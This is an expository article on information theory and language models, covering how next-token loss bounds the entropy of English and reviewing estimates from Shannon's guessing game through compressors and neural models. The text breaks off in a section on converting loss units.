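# Statistical language models and the predictability of text: what next-token prediction measures about structure in language

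## Entropy, redundancy and the loss of a language model

A statistical language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Given "I really like", it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and these add up to 1. A good model gives "chocolate" a higher probability than "of". In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and worked out how well the previous one or two letters predict whether a vowel comes next. Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, applied the method to English words in 1948. A speech recognition group at IBM later introduced the terms "language model" and "perplexity", according to the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*.

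The large language models of the 2020s are neural networks, and the first stage of their training is still a prediction exercise of this kind. They predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. One small open model, OLMo 2 1B, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and its tokens average 4.79 characters in ordinary web text (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. The loss combines how unpredictable the text is in itself with how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction. How much researchers can learn about language from a falling loss depends on how well they can separate the two.

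### Surprisal and entropy

If a model gives probability q to the token that comes next, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ q bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a token with probability 1 has 0 bits. The logarithm is convenient because probabilities multiply along a text while their logarithms add, so the surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The loss, or cross-entropy loss, is that sum divided by the number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the calculation for "I really like chocolate", averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. Machine learning papers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

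Surprisal depends on a model and a particular token. Entropy is a property of the source that produces the text. If the possible outcomes have true probabilities p(x), their entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the surprisal that someone with the true probabilities would meet on average. *N-gram Language Models* borrows an example from the racetrack. A gambler wires a bookmaker the number of one of eight horses. The gambler picks the first horse half the time, the next three with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and each of the last four with probability 1/64. The entropy of the choice is 2 bits, against 3 bits if all eight were equally likely. Those figures are also message lengths. A plain binary number for the horse takes three digits every time, but a code that uses 0 for the favourite, 10 for the second horse and six digits for each outsider averages two, and no code can do better.

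In text, the next symbol depends on what came before, so the useful quantity is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given a certain number of preceding symbols. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon showed that extra context never raises this average, though a particular context may leave the reader less sure than before. Let F₁ be the uncertainty with no context, F₂ the uncertainty with one preceding symbol, and so on. This sequence never rises and cannot go below zero, so it converges to a limit, the entropy rate H. For large N, nearly all the probability lies on roughly 2^(HN) of the possible strings of N symbols, and these are all about equally likely.

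The limit assumes a stationary source, one whose statistics do not change over time. Estimating it from one long sample also requires the source to be ergodic, which roughly means that every long sample ends up with the same statistics. Natural language is not stationary, since the probability of the next word can depend on events arbitrarily far back and on the time of writing. "The entropy rate of English" is therefore an idealisation, and it makes most sense for a fixed collection of texts.

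### Redundancy

Shannon used an alphabet of 27 symbols for English, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, which is the most that any source with this alphabet can produce. Redundancy is the share of that maximum which the regularities of the language remove:

redundancy = 1 − H / log₂ 27.

Letter frequencies alone bring the figure down to 4.03 bits, a redundancy of 15%. With the previous letter as context it is 3.32 bits, or 30%. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, put the entropy at something like one bit per letter once the context reaches 100 letters, on the strength of an experiment in which people guessed text letter by letter. One bit out of 4.75 leaves a redundancy of 79%; Shannon wrote "roughly 75%". (Shannon called the ratio H / log₂ 27 the "relative entropy". Modern authors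 use that phrase for something else, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that appears below.)

The 1948 paper relates redundancy to crossword puzzles. In a language with no redundancy, every string of letters would be acceptable text and any filled grid would be a valid crossword. With too much redundancy, the words constrain each other too tightly for large grids to be possible. Shannon calculated that, if the constraints are fairly chaotic and random, large two-dimensional puzzles are just possible at 50% redundancy and three-dimensional ones at 33%.

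Redundancy depends on the alphabet used to calculate it. A model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens has a maximum entropy of 16.6 bits per token, so a redundancy percentage calculated over tokens is not comparable with Shannon's percentage for letters.

### Why the loss is an upper bound

Fix one position in a text, together with everything that comes before it. Let p(w) be the true probability that token w comes next, and q(w) the probability that the model assigns. "True" needs a gloss, because a text contains only one continuation. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take p to be the distribution of human writers' choices at that point, and attribute its entropy to the many words a writer could reasonably pick. The expected surprisal at this position is

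Σ p(w) log₂ [1 / q(w)].

Now write 1/q as (1/p) × (p/q). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the expression splits in two:

Σ p(w) log₂ [1 / p(w)] + Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)].

The first sum does not contain q at all. It is the entropy of the next token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, describe as the expected number of extra bits that come from encoding data from p with a code built for q. Average both sums over the positions of a long text and the first becomes the entropy rate, so that

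loss = entropy rate + excess loss.

The excess cannot be negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1. Setting x = q/p, multiplying by p and summing over the tokens gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0, because p and q each sum to 1. The divergence (in nats) is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is at least zero, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token.

This is why the loss of any model, from a table of letter counts to a frontier system, is an upper bound on the entropy rate. The argument requires only that the model's probabilities sum to 1. A better model gives a tighter bound. The bound holds for the average over fresh text from the source, not for every passage. It also no longer applies if the model memorised the test text in training, because the loss then reflects recall instead of prediction.

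The second term has several names. Arora and Goyal call it "excess entropy", and Braverman, Chen and colleagues call it "Bayes regret" in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019).

### A source with two symbols

A toy source that produces only A and B illustrates the split. The first symbol is equally likely to be A or B, and each later symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The output consists of runs that average ten symbols, and A and B are equally common over a long stretch.

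In a two-symbol sequence where each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, a model that ignores context can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each symbol, for a loss of 1 bit per symbol. A model with the right probabilities has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits on a repeat and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits on a switch. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per symbol, which is the entropy rate. A longer context does not reduce the loss further, since the next symbol depends only on the last one. The redundancy is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531, or 53%.

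A model that uses the last symbol but assigns 0.8 to a repeat instead of 0.9 has a loss of 0.322 bits on each repeat and 2.322 bits on each switch. The source repeats nine times in ten, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.322 + 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.522 bits per symbol. This exceeds the entropy by 0.522 − 0.469 = 0.053 bits per symbol. The divergence formula gives the same excess: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) = 0.153 − 0.100 = 0.053. Over a thousand symbols, the total losses of the three predictors are about 1,000, 522 and 469 bits.

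The model without context has an excess loss of 0.531, even though one half is the correct probability when the context is unknown. Excess loss therefore includes the loss from failing to use context as well as the loss from wrong probabilities.

Nobody could recover the two parts from the figure 0.522 alone, because a perfect model of a slightly less regular source, one that repeats with probability 0.8825, has the same loss and no excess. For a source with two symbols, one can separate the parts by counting how often the source repeats itself. Counting does not work for long contexts in language. Shannon's alphabet allows some 200 trillion strings of ten symbols, and a context of a few sentences will hardly ever occur twice, so nobody can tabulate what follows it.

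Arora and Goyal illustrate the point with a sentence devised by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of 1 bit, all of it excess. But it took human judgement to establish that the answer was certain, because the loss alone can't distinguish this bit from the 1 bit of loss on a fair coin toss.

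We can measure how much one model improves on another without knowing the entropy of English. If two models predict the same text, the entropy term is the same for both and cancels, so the difference between their losses is exactly the difference between their excess losses. Measuring how much improvement remains does require an independent estimate of the entropy.

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, instead of the loss itself. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, or e to the power of the loss in nats, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Braverman and colleagues interpret the exponential of the entropy rate as the average number of plausible next words, and a model's perplexity as an upper bound on that number. For the toy source, the lowest possible perplexity is 2^0.469 = 1.38. The model that assigns 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.44, and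 the model without context has a perplexity of 2.

### Prediction as compression

The better the probabilities assigned to a text, the shorter the message that can encode it. This relationship is exact, and Shannon illustrated it in 1951 with a thought experiment. A reader guesses a text letter by letter, and someone records a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each wrong one. The reduced text contains all the information in the original, because the reader's identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could use it to recover every letter.

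Arithmetic coding is the method that does this for a model's probabilities. It represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The coder starts with that entire interval and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurs, divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. Take the toy source with the correct probabilities and the string AAAB, with A always at the lower end:

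- The first A has probability 0.5 and leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5.
- Each further A keeps the lower nine tenths, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45 and then to 0–0.405.
- The B keeps the top tenth, from 0.3645 to 0.405.

The width, 0.0405, is the product of the four probabilities, and its negative logarithm, 4.63 bits, is the total surprisal of the string. The coder needs enough binary digits to specify a range inside the final interval. Six are enough here, since 011000 covers 0.375 to 0.3906. A decoder with the same model starts from the full interval, checks at each step which symbol's part contains the number, and reads off A, A, A, B. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that rounding up to whole digits adds less than two bits for the entire text, however long. On a long text, the file size per token is therefore practically equal to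 the loss, so training a model on next-token prediction minimises the length of a compressed file.

The same short string shows why the upper bound applies to averages. The model that assigns 0.8 to a repeat gives AAAB a surprisal of 3.97 bits, which is lower than the surprisal under the true probabilities. This is because AAAB contains one switch in three opportunities, while the source averages one in ten. Over a long output, the true probabilities give the lower surprisal.

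Conversely, any compressor defines a predictor. If adding a symbol to a file makes the compressed version 3 bits longer, we can treat that symbol as having probability 2⁻³, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate text and other data with gzip, a common compression program.

Language models compress text very well, though less well when the text has little redundancy. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on a megabyte of English news published in 2026, after the model's weights were released. Gzip reduced the news from 8 bits per byte to 3.03, and the model reduced it to 0.60. The model reduced James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which Shannon had named in 1948 as an extreme of low redundancy in English prose, to 1.87.

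Decoding text compressed with a language model requires the model too, and even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters, takes up about 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the total was 1,409% of the original size with the weights included. This makes the method impractical for sending a single file. The size of the weights matters much less for estimating the entropy of English, which is about how unpredictable a new text is to a reader who already knows the language. The weights stand in for that knowledge.

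### A model's own uncertainty

A model's output at each position is a full probability distribution, and that distribution has an entropy of its own. Anyone can compute it before the next token arrives. Surprisal needs the real token. The first is the uncertainty that the model's forecast expresses, the second what the forecast costs when the text goes on. For the toy source, the averages come out as follows, in bits per symbol:

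| Probability assigned to a repeat | Entropy of the forecast | Loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.499 | 0.030 |

At 0.8 the model is underconfident, meaning that its forecast is more uncertain than the results warrant. At 0.95 it is overconfident, and the loss exceeds the entropy of the forecast. The two columns are equal for a correct model, but also for the model that ignores context, which is the worst predictor of the four. Equal values therefore show only that a model's uncertainty is about right on average for the information it uses, not that the model is accurate or uses all the relevant information. The loss is an upper bound on the true entropy rate, but the entropy of the forecast is not a bound, and at 0.95 it lies well below the true rate.

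Scheibner and colleagues compared the average entropy of the forecasts with the average loss for four models on real text. In three of them, the two averages agreed closely once the context was long. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy of the forecasts was consistently lower than the loss, although its loss was in line with that of the other models. Using Qwen3's own uncertainty to estimate the entropy of English would therefore have given too low a figure. The other three models may be very close to the true distribution, but Scheibner and colleagues note that this is not the only possible explanation for the agreement.

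A further gap appears when a model generates text instead of predicting existing text, because each token it produces becomes context for the next and small errors feed back. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real web text and 61.2 on text it generated. They also proved that, in the worst case, a small excess loss per token gives little control over the entropy of long generated passages. Cao, Valiant and Liang repeated the measurement in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), using base models (models fresh from next-token training) with up to about 70 billion parameters. The entropy of the generated text again rose with length, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. On prose, the larger models were hardly better than the small ones. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base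 model into an assistant, raised the loss on human text and lowered the entropy of the output, so much that the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. Estimates of the entropy of English rely on the loss on human text, because the entropy of a model's own output is a poor guide to how predictable human text is.

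## How the entropy of English has been estimated

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind English text, so every estimate of its entropy relies on a substitute for them: a table of counts, a person, a compression program or a neural network. The estimates have fallen from 2.3 bits per character in 1948 to less than half a bit in 2025. Better predictors and longer contexts account for most of the fall, but the texts and alphabets also changed. Some of the estimates are upper bounds, and others come from methods that can underestimate the entropy.

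### Counting strings

The direct way to estimate the entropy of English is to count strings of letters, because the uncertainty about a letter given the N − 1 letters before it depends only on how often each string of N letters occurs. In 1951, frequency tables covered strings of at most three letters, and Shannon used them to estimate 3.1 bits per letter for the 27-symbol alphabet. To account for longer strings, Shannon used word frequencies. "The" makes up about 7% of English text, and the word of frequency rank n has a probability of roughly 0.1/n. These probabilities add up to 1 at rank 8,727, and the resulting distribution has an entropy of 11.82 bits per word. Dividing by the average word length of 4.5 letters plus a space gives about 2.1 bits per character.

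Tables of longer strings soon require more text than anyone has. The number of possible strings grows 27-fold with each added letter, from 19,683 strings of three letters to 14 million of five. Most of the longer ones are gibberish that never occurs, so the number of ordinary strings is closer to 2 raised to the total entropy of the string. The upper bounds from Shannon's guessing experiment (described below) give a rough estimate of that entropy. They add up to 26.6 bits for the first ten letters of a passage, or about 100 million strings, and to 37 bits for fifteen letters, or about 130 billion. A reliable table would require text in which each of the common strings appears many times.

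Too small a sample also biases the estimate downwards. If a string of twelve letters occurs once in the sample, only one letter follows it, so that letter's estimated probability is 1. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) used direct counts on 20.3 million characters. A sample of that size contains at most 20.3 million different strings of any one length, so the entropy calculated from its counts cannot exceed log₂ of 20.3 million, or 24.3 bits per string. That is less than 1 bit per letter for strings of 25 letters and less than a quarter of a bit for strings of 100. The same limit would apply to letters drawn at random, whose true entropy is 4.75 bits each.

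*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) has this problem. It compares essays from 18 language models with written and spoken American English by counting characters, up to a context length of 6. With about 45 symbols, there are 45⁴, or 4.1 million, possible combinations of four characters and 8.3 billion of six, while the human samples contained 11.5 million words of writing and 3.1 million of speech. Scharringhausen acknowledges the undersampling. A curve fitted to the six points and extended to infinite context gave 0.716 bits for written English, 1.255 for spoken English and about 0.6 for the models. For two sets of model output, both generated with the most random sampling setting, the fitted entropy was below zero, which is impossible. The paper labels its figures as bits per word, and 0.716 bits per word would be about an eighth of a bit per letter. Assistant models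 may well write with less entropy than people, as Cao and colleagues found using another method, but counts of this kind can't establish it.

Statisticians have designed entropy estimators for samples that are small relative to the number of possible states. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (Han, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) presents one and applies it to words in the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of news text. The best models of the time had a loss of 4.55 bits per word on this benchmark. Han and colleagues estimated that this was at least 0.89 bits above the entropy rate, the lowest loss any model could reach. The entropy rate would then be at most 3.66 bits per word, or roughly 0.7 bits per character.

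### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon dealt with the shortage of text by using speakers' knowledge of their language. A subject guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage until they get it right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 of them, two guesses for 8, and more than five for only 8.

To see how the score depends on context, Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and had the subject guess each one letter by letter from the beginning. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter, pair, triple and word frequencies. In another test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next letter correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100.

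The numbers of guesses contain the same information as the text, for the reason the identical twin illustrated. Let q₁ be the share of letters guessed at the first attempt, q₂ the share guessed at the second, and so on. Shannon proved that

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

The right-hand side is the entropy the guess numbers would have if each were an independent draw. Dependence between them can only lower their entropy, so this upper bound holds however well or badly the subject guesses. The left-hand side is the smallest entropy consistent with the observed shares of the guess numbers, provided the subject always guesses in the true order of probability.

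A gap remains between the bounds because languages with different entropies can give the same guessing scores. Suppose a subject guesses the next letter correctly on the first try 80% of the time and on the second try the other 20%. The upper bound is then 0.722 bits and the lower bound is 2 × 0.2 × log₂ 2 = 0.4 bits, and a language could have either entropy. If every position has two candidates with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.722 bits. If 60% of positions are certain and the rest have two equally likely letters, the average is 0.4 bits. The subject would get the same scores in both languages, so a longer experiment would not narrow the gap.

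Shannon's lower and upper bounds on the entropy of English were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter with no context, 1.0 and 1.8 with seven letters known, and 0.6 and 1.3 with 100 letters known. He took this as evidence for a value near one bit. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fit an entropy per letter that keeps declining as the context grows, without leveling off. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) explains the one-bit figure by modeling text as a tree of meaningful units.

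Shannon's measurements were rough. Sampling error made his upper bound rise from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the subject knew six preceding letters instead of five, although more context cannot raise the true uncertainty. As another check, Shannon had the subject guess a passage backwards. The entropy is the same in both directions, so an ideal guesser would do equally well. The subject got 70 of 101 letters at the first attempt going forwards and 66 going backwards. These scores are closer than one might expect, since guessing backwards feels much harder.

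The figure of 0.6 bits is not a firm lower bound, because people do not guess in the ideal order, and poor guessing raises both the lower and upper bounds. Shannon judged from rough calculations that the formula's lower bound was loose enough to more than offset this. Cover and King, who redesigned the experiment in 1978, were less confident and called the result a lower bound to an upper bound. A model with a loss below 0.6 bits would therefore not contradict Shannon's theorem.

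### Betting instead of guessing

Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, asked their subjects to bet. Before each letter, the subject divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol comes back 27-fold and the other stakes are lost. If the subject put a share b on the correct symbol, the capital changes by a factor of 27b. After n letters, a starting capital of 1 has become

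S = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ.

Cover and King's estimate is (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ S) log₂ 27, where S is the subject's capital after betting on n letters, starting from one dollar. Since S = 27ⁿ ∏ bᵢ, where bᵢ is the fraction of capital bet on the letter that occurred at position i, the estimate simplifies to −(1/n) Σ log₂ bᵢ, the average surprisal of the text under the subject's bets. The subject therefore acts as a language model, and the estimate is that model's loss. A subject who always bets evenly on all 27 symbols keeps the starting capital and scores 4.75 bits per letter. A subject who scores 1.3 bits per letter turns one dollar into about 10⁷⁸ dollars over 75 letters.

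Bets give more information than guesses because they show how much more likely the subject considers one letter than another. In the first of the two languages above, a good bettor always stakes 80% of their money on one letter and 20% on the other, which gives an estimate of 0.722 bits per letter. In the second, the bettor stakes everything on the certain letters and splits the money evenly where two letters are equally likely, which gives 0.4 bits per letter. If the subject knows the true probabilities, the estimate converges to the true entropy. Otherwise it converges to an upper bound.

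In one experiment, twelve subjects bet on 75 letters from Malone's biography. Individually, they scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per letter, and a weighted combination of their bets gave 1.25. In another, two subjects bet on 220 characters from a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. The betting method is better in theory, but the sample was very small, and people find it hard to assign probabilities to 27 options over and over. When later researchers tried the method with online participants, most gave up before finishing.

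### Guessing games on the internet

*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) repeated Shannon's experiment, whose only subject had been his wife, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The 683 participants made 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, reduced to capital letters and spaces. A session ended when the participant had used as many guesses as the sentence had characters. The upper bound on the entropy rate fell to 1.41 bits per character at the 70th position, the last one with enough data for a reliable estimate.

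Ren and colleagues had enough sessions to measure how sample size affects the estimate. For each sample size, they drew a thousand random subsets of the sessions and extrapolated each subset's upper bound to infinite context. With 100 sessions, the estimates averaged 1.34, and 90% fell between 1.12 and 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, they averaged 1.41, and 90% fell between 1.38 and 1.44. Smaller samples give lower estimates on average because they miss rare outcomes, such as a letter that takes a dozen guesses. Shannon had 100 samples for each context length, so his figure of 1.3 may be too low as an upper bound for that subject.

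Ren and colleagues' final estimate is 1.22 bits per character, based on the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter. They reason that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so careless participants should be excluded. But a session can also need few guesses because the sentence was easy, or because the participant was lucky or looked the sentence up online, which the experimenters could not prevent.

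Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, show how much the selection matters. They recruited 184 volunteers, mostly through the messaging service Telegram, and used 136 sentences from five news articles. To keep people interested, they revealed the first 70 characters of each sentence and started the game there. They collected 17,023 predictions and removed 30 sessions that were improbably good. The upper bound then depended on how many of the worst sessions they dropped:

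| Share of worst sessions dropped | Upper bound (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.38 |
| 65% | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

They chose 65% on the grounds that volunteers are less committed than paid workers and that the statistical uncertainty there was among the smallest. Nothing else in the sequence gives a reason to stop at 65%. Their 95% interval from resampling the sessions, 1.10 to 1.19, does not contain their estimate of 1.20, and they attribute this to the same small-sample bias that Ren and colleagues found. The agreement between 1.20 for Ukrainian and 1.22 for English is therefore weak evidence that the two languages are equally predictable.

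### Models as measuring instruments

Researchers can measure a model's loss on millions of characters, far more text than a person could work through in a guessing experiment. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, were the first to do this at scale. At IBM they built a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, using 583 million words of news, legal depositions, parliamentary debates, office correspondence and books. Many three-word sequences never occur even in that much text, so the model blends the frequencies of triples, pairs and single words. They tested it on the Brown Corpus (not named after the paper's author), which contains a million words from 500 American documents published in 1961.

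The result was 1.75 bits per character. The words accounted for 1.61 bits, the spelling of words outside the 293,181-entry vocabulary for 0.08, capital letters for 0.04 and spacing for 0.02. Brown and colleagues kept the test text, the Brown Corpus, out of the model's construction. Even restricting the model to the characters that occur in the corpus would have lowered the figure and invalidated the bound. They called the model's linguistic basis "almost moronic" and published the figure as a challenge for others to beat.

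Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, pointed out that Brown and colleagues' 1.75 bits per character and Cover and King's 1.25 refer to different texts and alphabets, since Brown and colleagues predicted 95 printable characters and not 27. To test a model on the text Cover and King had used, they scanned all six volumes of Malone's biography of Jefferson. Their compressor used PPM (prediction by partial matching), which records which characters have followed each short context and blends the predictions from contexts of different lengths. On the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, in 27 symbols, PPM needed 2.40 bits per character when it started with no training text. It needed 1.49 when it had first processed the rest of the biography and frequent letter pairs were treated as single symbols. Adding Jefferson's own writings reduced this to 1.46,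 while adding the entire Brown Corpus instead, a longer but unrelated text, gave 1.48. On the 75 letters that Cover and King's subjects had bet on, however, PPM needed 1.73 bits per character, compared with 1.25 for the combined bettors.

A compressor that learns as it goes does badly at the start of a text, so its average rate falls as the text gets longer. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, tried to remove this cost by extrapolation. They ran a PPM compressor on 20 collections in six languages, of up to 7.8 gigabytes, and recorded the rate r(n) after n characters. They then fitted the curve

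r(n) = exp(A n^(β−1) + h′), with β below 1.

As n grows, the term with A approaches zero and the rate approaches exp(h′), their estimate of the entropy rate. The estimates were about 20% below the rates the compressor achieved, with English at 1.32 bits per character. They concluded that the entropy rate is positive in all six languages.

An extrapolated figure is no longer an upper bound, because it depends on a curve chosen because it fitted the data. Ren and colleagues report that, for English, this curve gives a limit about 0.2 bits lower than a plain power law does.

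Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, estimated the entropy of English by extrapolating the loss of a neural network. They trained a recurrent network with 46 million parameters on the One Billion Word news text, varying the amount of training data and the context length, which went up to 50 characters. The lowest loss they measured was 1.21 bits per character. Extending the trend to unlimited training data gave 1.14, and extending it to unlimited data and context gave 1.12. They warn that the second fit is sensitive to which data points it includes.

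They applied the same extrapolation to two older methods on the same text. It lowered the rate from a measured 1.45 to 1.21 for a model based on counts of character strings, and from 1.44 to 1.30 for PPM. All the methods should have reached the same limit if the procedure recovered the entropy of the text, but each appears to approach its own limit, set by what that kind of model can learn. The count-based model, for example, gained nothing from contexts longer than about ten characters.

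The measured losses of later neural models are below these extrapolated limits. Scheibner and colleagues found that the losses of their four open models lie within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, and fall below half a bit per character with contexts of thousands of characters. Because web text may overlap with the models' training data, the researchers also collected dated BBC articles for testing. Greene's measurement of 0.60 bits per byte avoids this problem because it used news published after the model's release.

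Lavreniuk and colleagues tested base models on the same Ukrainian articles that their volunteers saw, all published after the models' training data ended. Google's Gemma 3 had a loss of 0.98 bits per character with 1 billion parameters and 0.72 with 27 billion, compared with 1.20 for the selected human sessions, although the models also had to predict capitals and punctuation. The researchers suspect overfitting to news because 0.72 is close to the human lower bound of 0.60. That closeness does not seem to be a problem, since the loss on unseen news is a valid upper bound on the entropy of news of that kind, and 0.72 is still above 0.60. Their printed formula for the lower bound, Σ qᵢ log₂ i, also always gives a smaller value than Shannon's.

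The table gives the main estimates together. Unless it says otherwise, a figure is an upper bound.

| Study | Text | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | *Jefferson the Virginian* | One subject guessing, 100 letters known | 0.6 to 1.3 (lower and upper bounds) |
| Cover and King, 1978 | 75 letters of the same book | Twelve subjects betting | 1.29 to 1.90 singly, 1.25 combined |
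| Brown and colleagues, 1992 | Brown Corpus, 95 characters | Word trigram model | 1.75 |
| Teahan and Cleary, 1996 | Last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian* | PPM with related training text | 1.46 |
| Takahira and colleagues, 2016 | English newspapers | PPM, extrapolated | 1.32 (not a bound) |
| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2018 | English news | Recurrent network | 1.21 measured, 1.12 extrapolated (not a bound) |
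| Ren and colleagues, 2019 | *Wall Street Journal* | 683 subjects guessing | 1.41 at the 70th character; 1.22 for the best sessions, extrapolated |
| Scheibner and colleagues, 2025 | Web text | Open language models, context of thousands of characters | Below 0.5 |
| Greene, 2026 | English news of 2026 | Qwen3-14B | 0.60 (per byte) |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues, 2026 | Ukrainian news | 184 volunteers guessing | 1.20 for selected sessions |
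| Lavreniuk and colleagues, 2026 | The same articles | Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 |

### Whether English has one entropy

The estimates in the table come from biographies, newspapers and web pages, and even a single method gives different estimates for different texts. Teahan and Cleary ran one compressor, without training text, on four collections reduced to 27 symbols. It used 1.46 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.54 for Malone's biography, 1.60 for the works of Jane Austen and 1.90 for the Brown Corpus. Shannon had noticed that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. Scheibner and colleagues found that language models also had a much higher loss on poems than on web text or Wikipedia.

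Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, compared authors by a method that needs no model. At each position in a text, it finds the shortest string starting there that has not occurred earlier. Long strings recur in predictable text, so these lengths are large. For a suitable stationary source, the average length grows as the logarithm of the amount of earlier text, divided by the entropy, so it gives an estimate of the entropy. Samples of 500,000 characters gave 0.92 bits per character for the Bible, 1.78 for Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce. These are not bounds, and the Bible's figure is far below what Teahan and Cleary's compressor achieved, but the Bible is more predictable than Austen by both methods. Kontoyiannis also made estimates from single sentences by Austen, using 75 letters of each, as Cover and King had done with Malone. Five sentences gave values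 from 1.25 to 1.84, a spread as wide as that between Cover and King's best and worst bettors.

Part of the variation may come from the predictors. The Brown Corpus consists of short extracts from 500 documents, so a compressor that learns from earlier text can reuse less there than in six volumes by one biographer. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the differences they found between genres came from the texts or from how much of each genre was in the models' training data.

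The methods also assume that text comes from a stationary and ergodic source. Takahira and colleagues found that this assumption failed in their data. The compression rate of the raw collections rose and fell as the topic changed, so they had to shuffle the documents and average over ten random orders to get smooth curves. The entropy rate has two standard definitions, one based on the entropy of a long text divided by its length and the other on the uncertainty about the next symbol given a long past. These have the same limit for a stationary source, but without stationarity they may differ, according to *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences*.

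Cover and King answered that many sources generate English, each with its own entropy. These entropies can still be averaged, but the average depends on the mixture of texts that the compiler of a collection chooses. Suppose half the texts in a library are as predictable as the Bible and half as predictable as the Brown Corpus, at Teahan and Cleary's 1.46 and 1.90 bits per character. A predictor needs at most one bit to identify which kind of text it has, and over a long text that bit has a negligible effect on the average. The library's entropy rate is then 1.68 bits per character, although no text in it has that rate. If nine texts in ten were as predictable as the Bible, the rate would be 1.50.

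## Tokenizers, test texts and the comparison of loss figures

A model's loss depends on the test text, just as a library's entropy rate depends on which books are in it. The reported figure also depends on the unit, which may be nats or bits per token, word, character or byte, and tokens differ between models.

### From nats per token to bits per character

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 925 stories from Reddit. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the loss is 2.56 / 0.693 = 3.69 bits per token. Dividing by the average number of characters per token gives 0.92 bits per character if tokens average four characters, and 1.23 if they average three.

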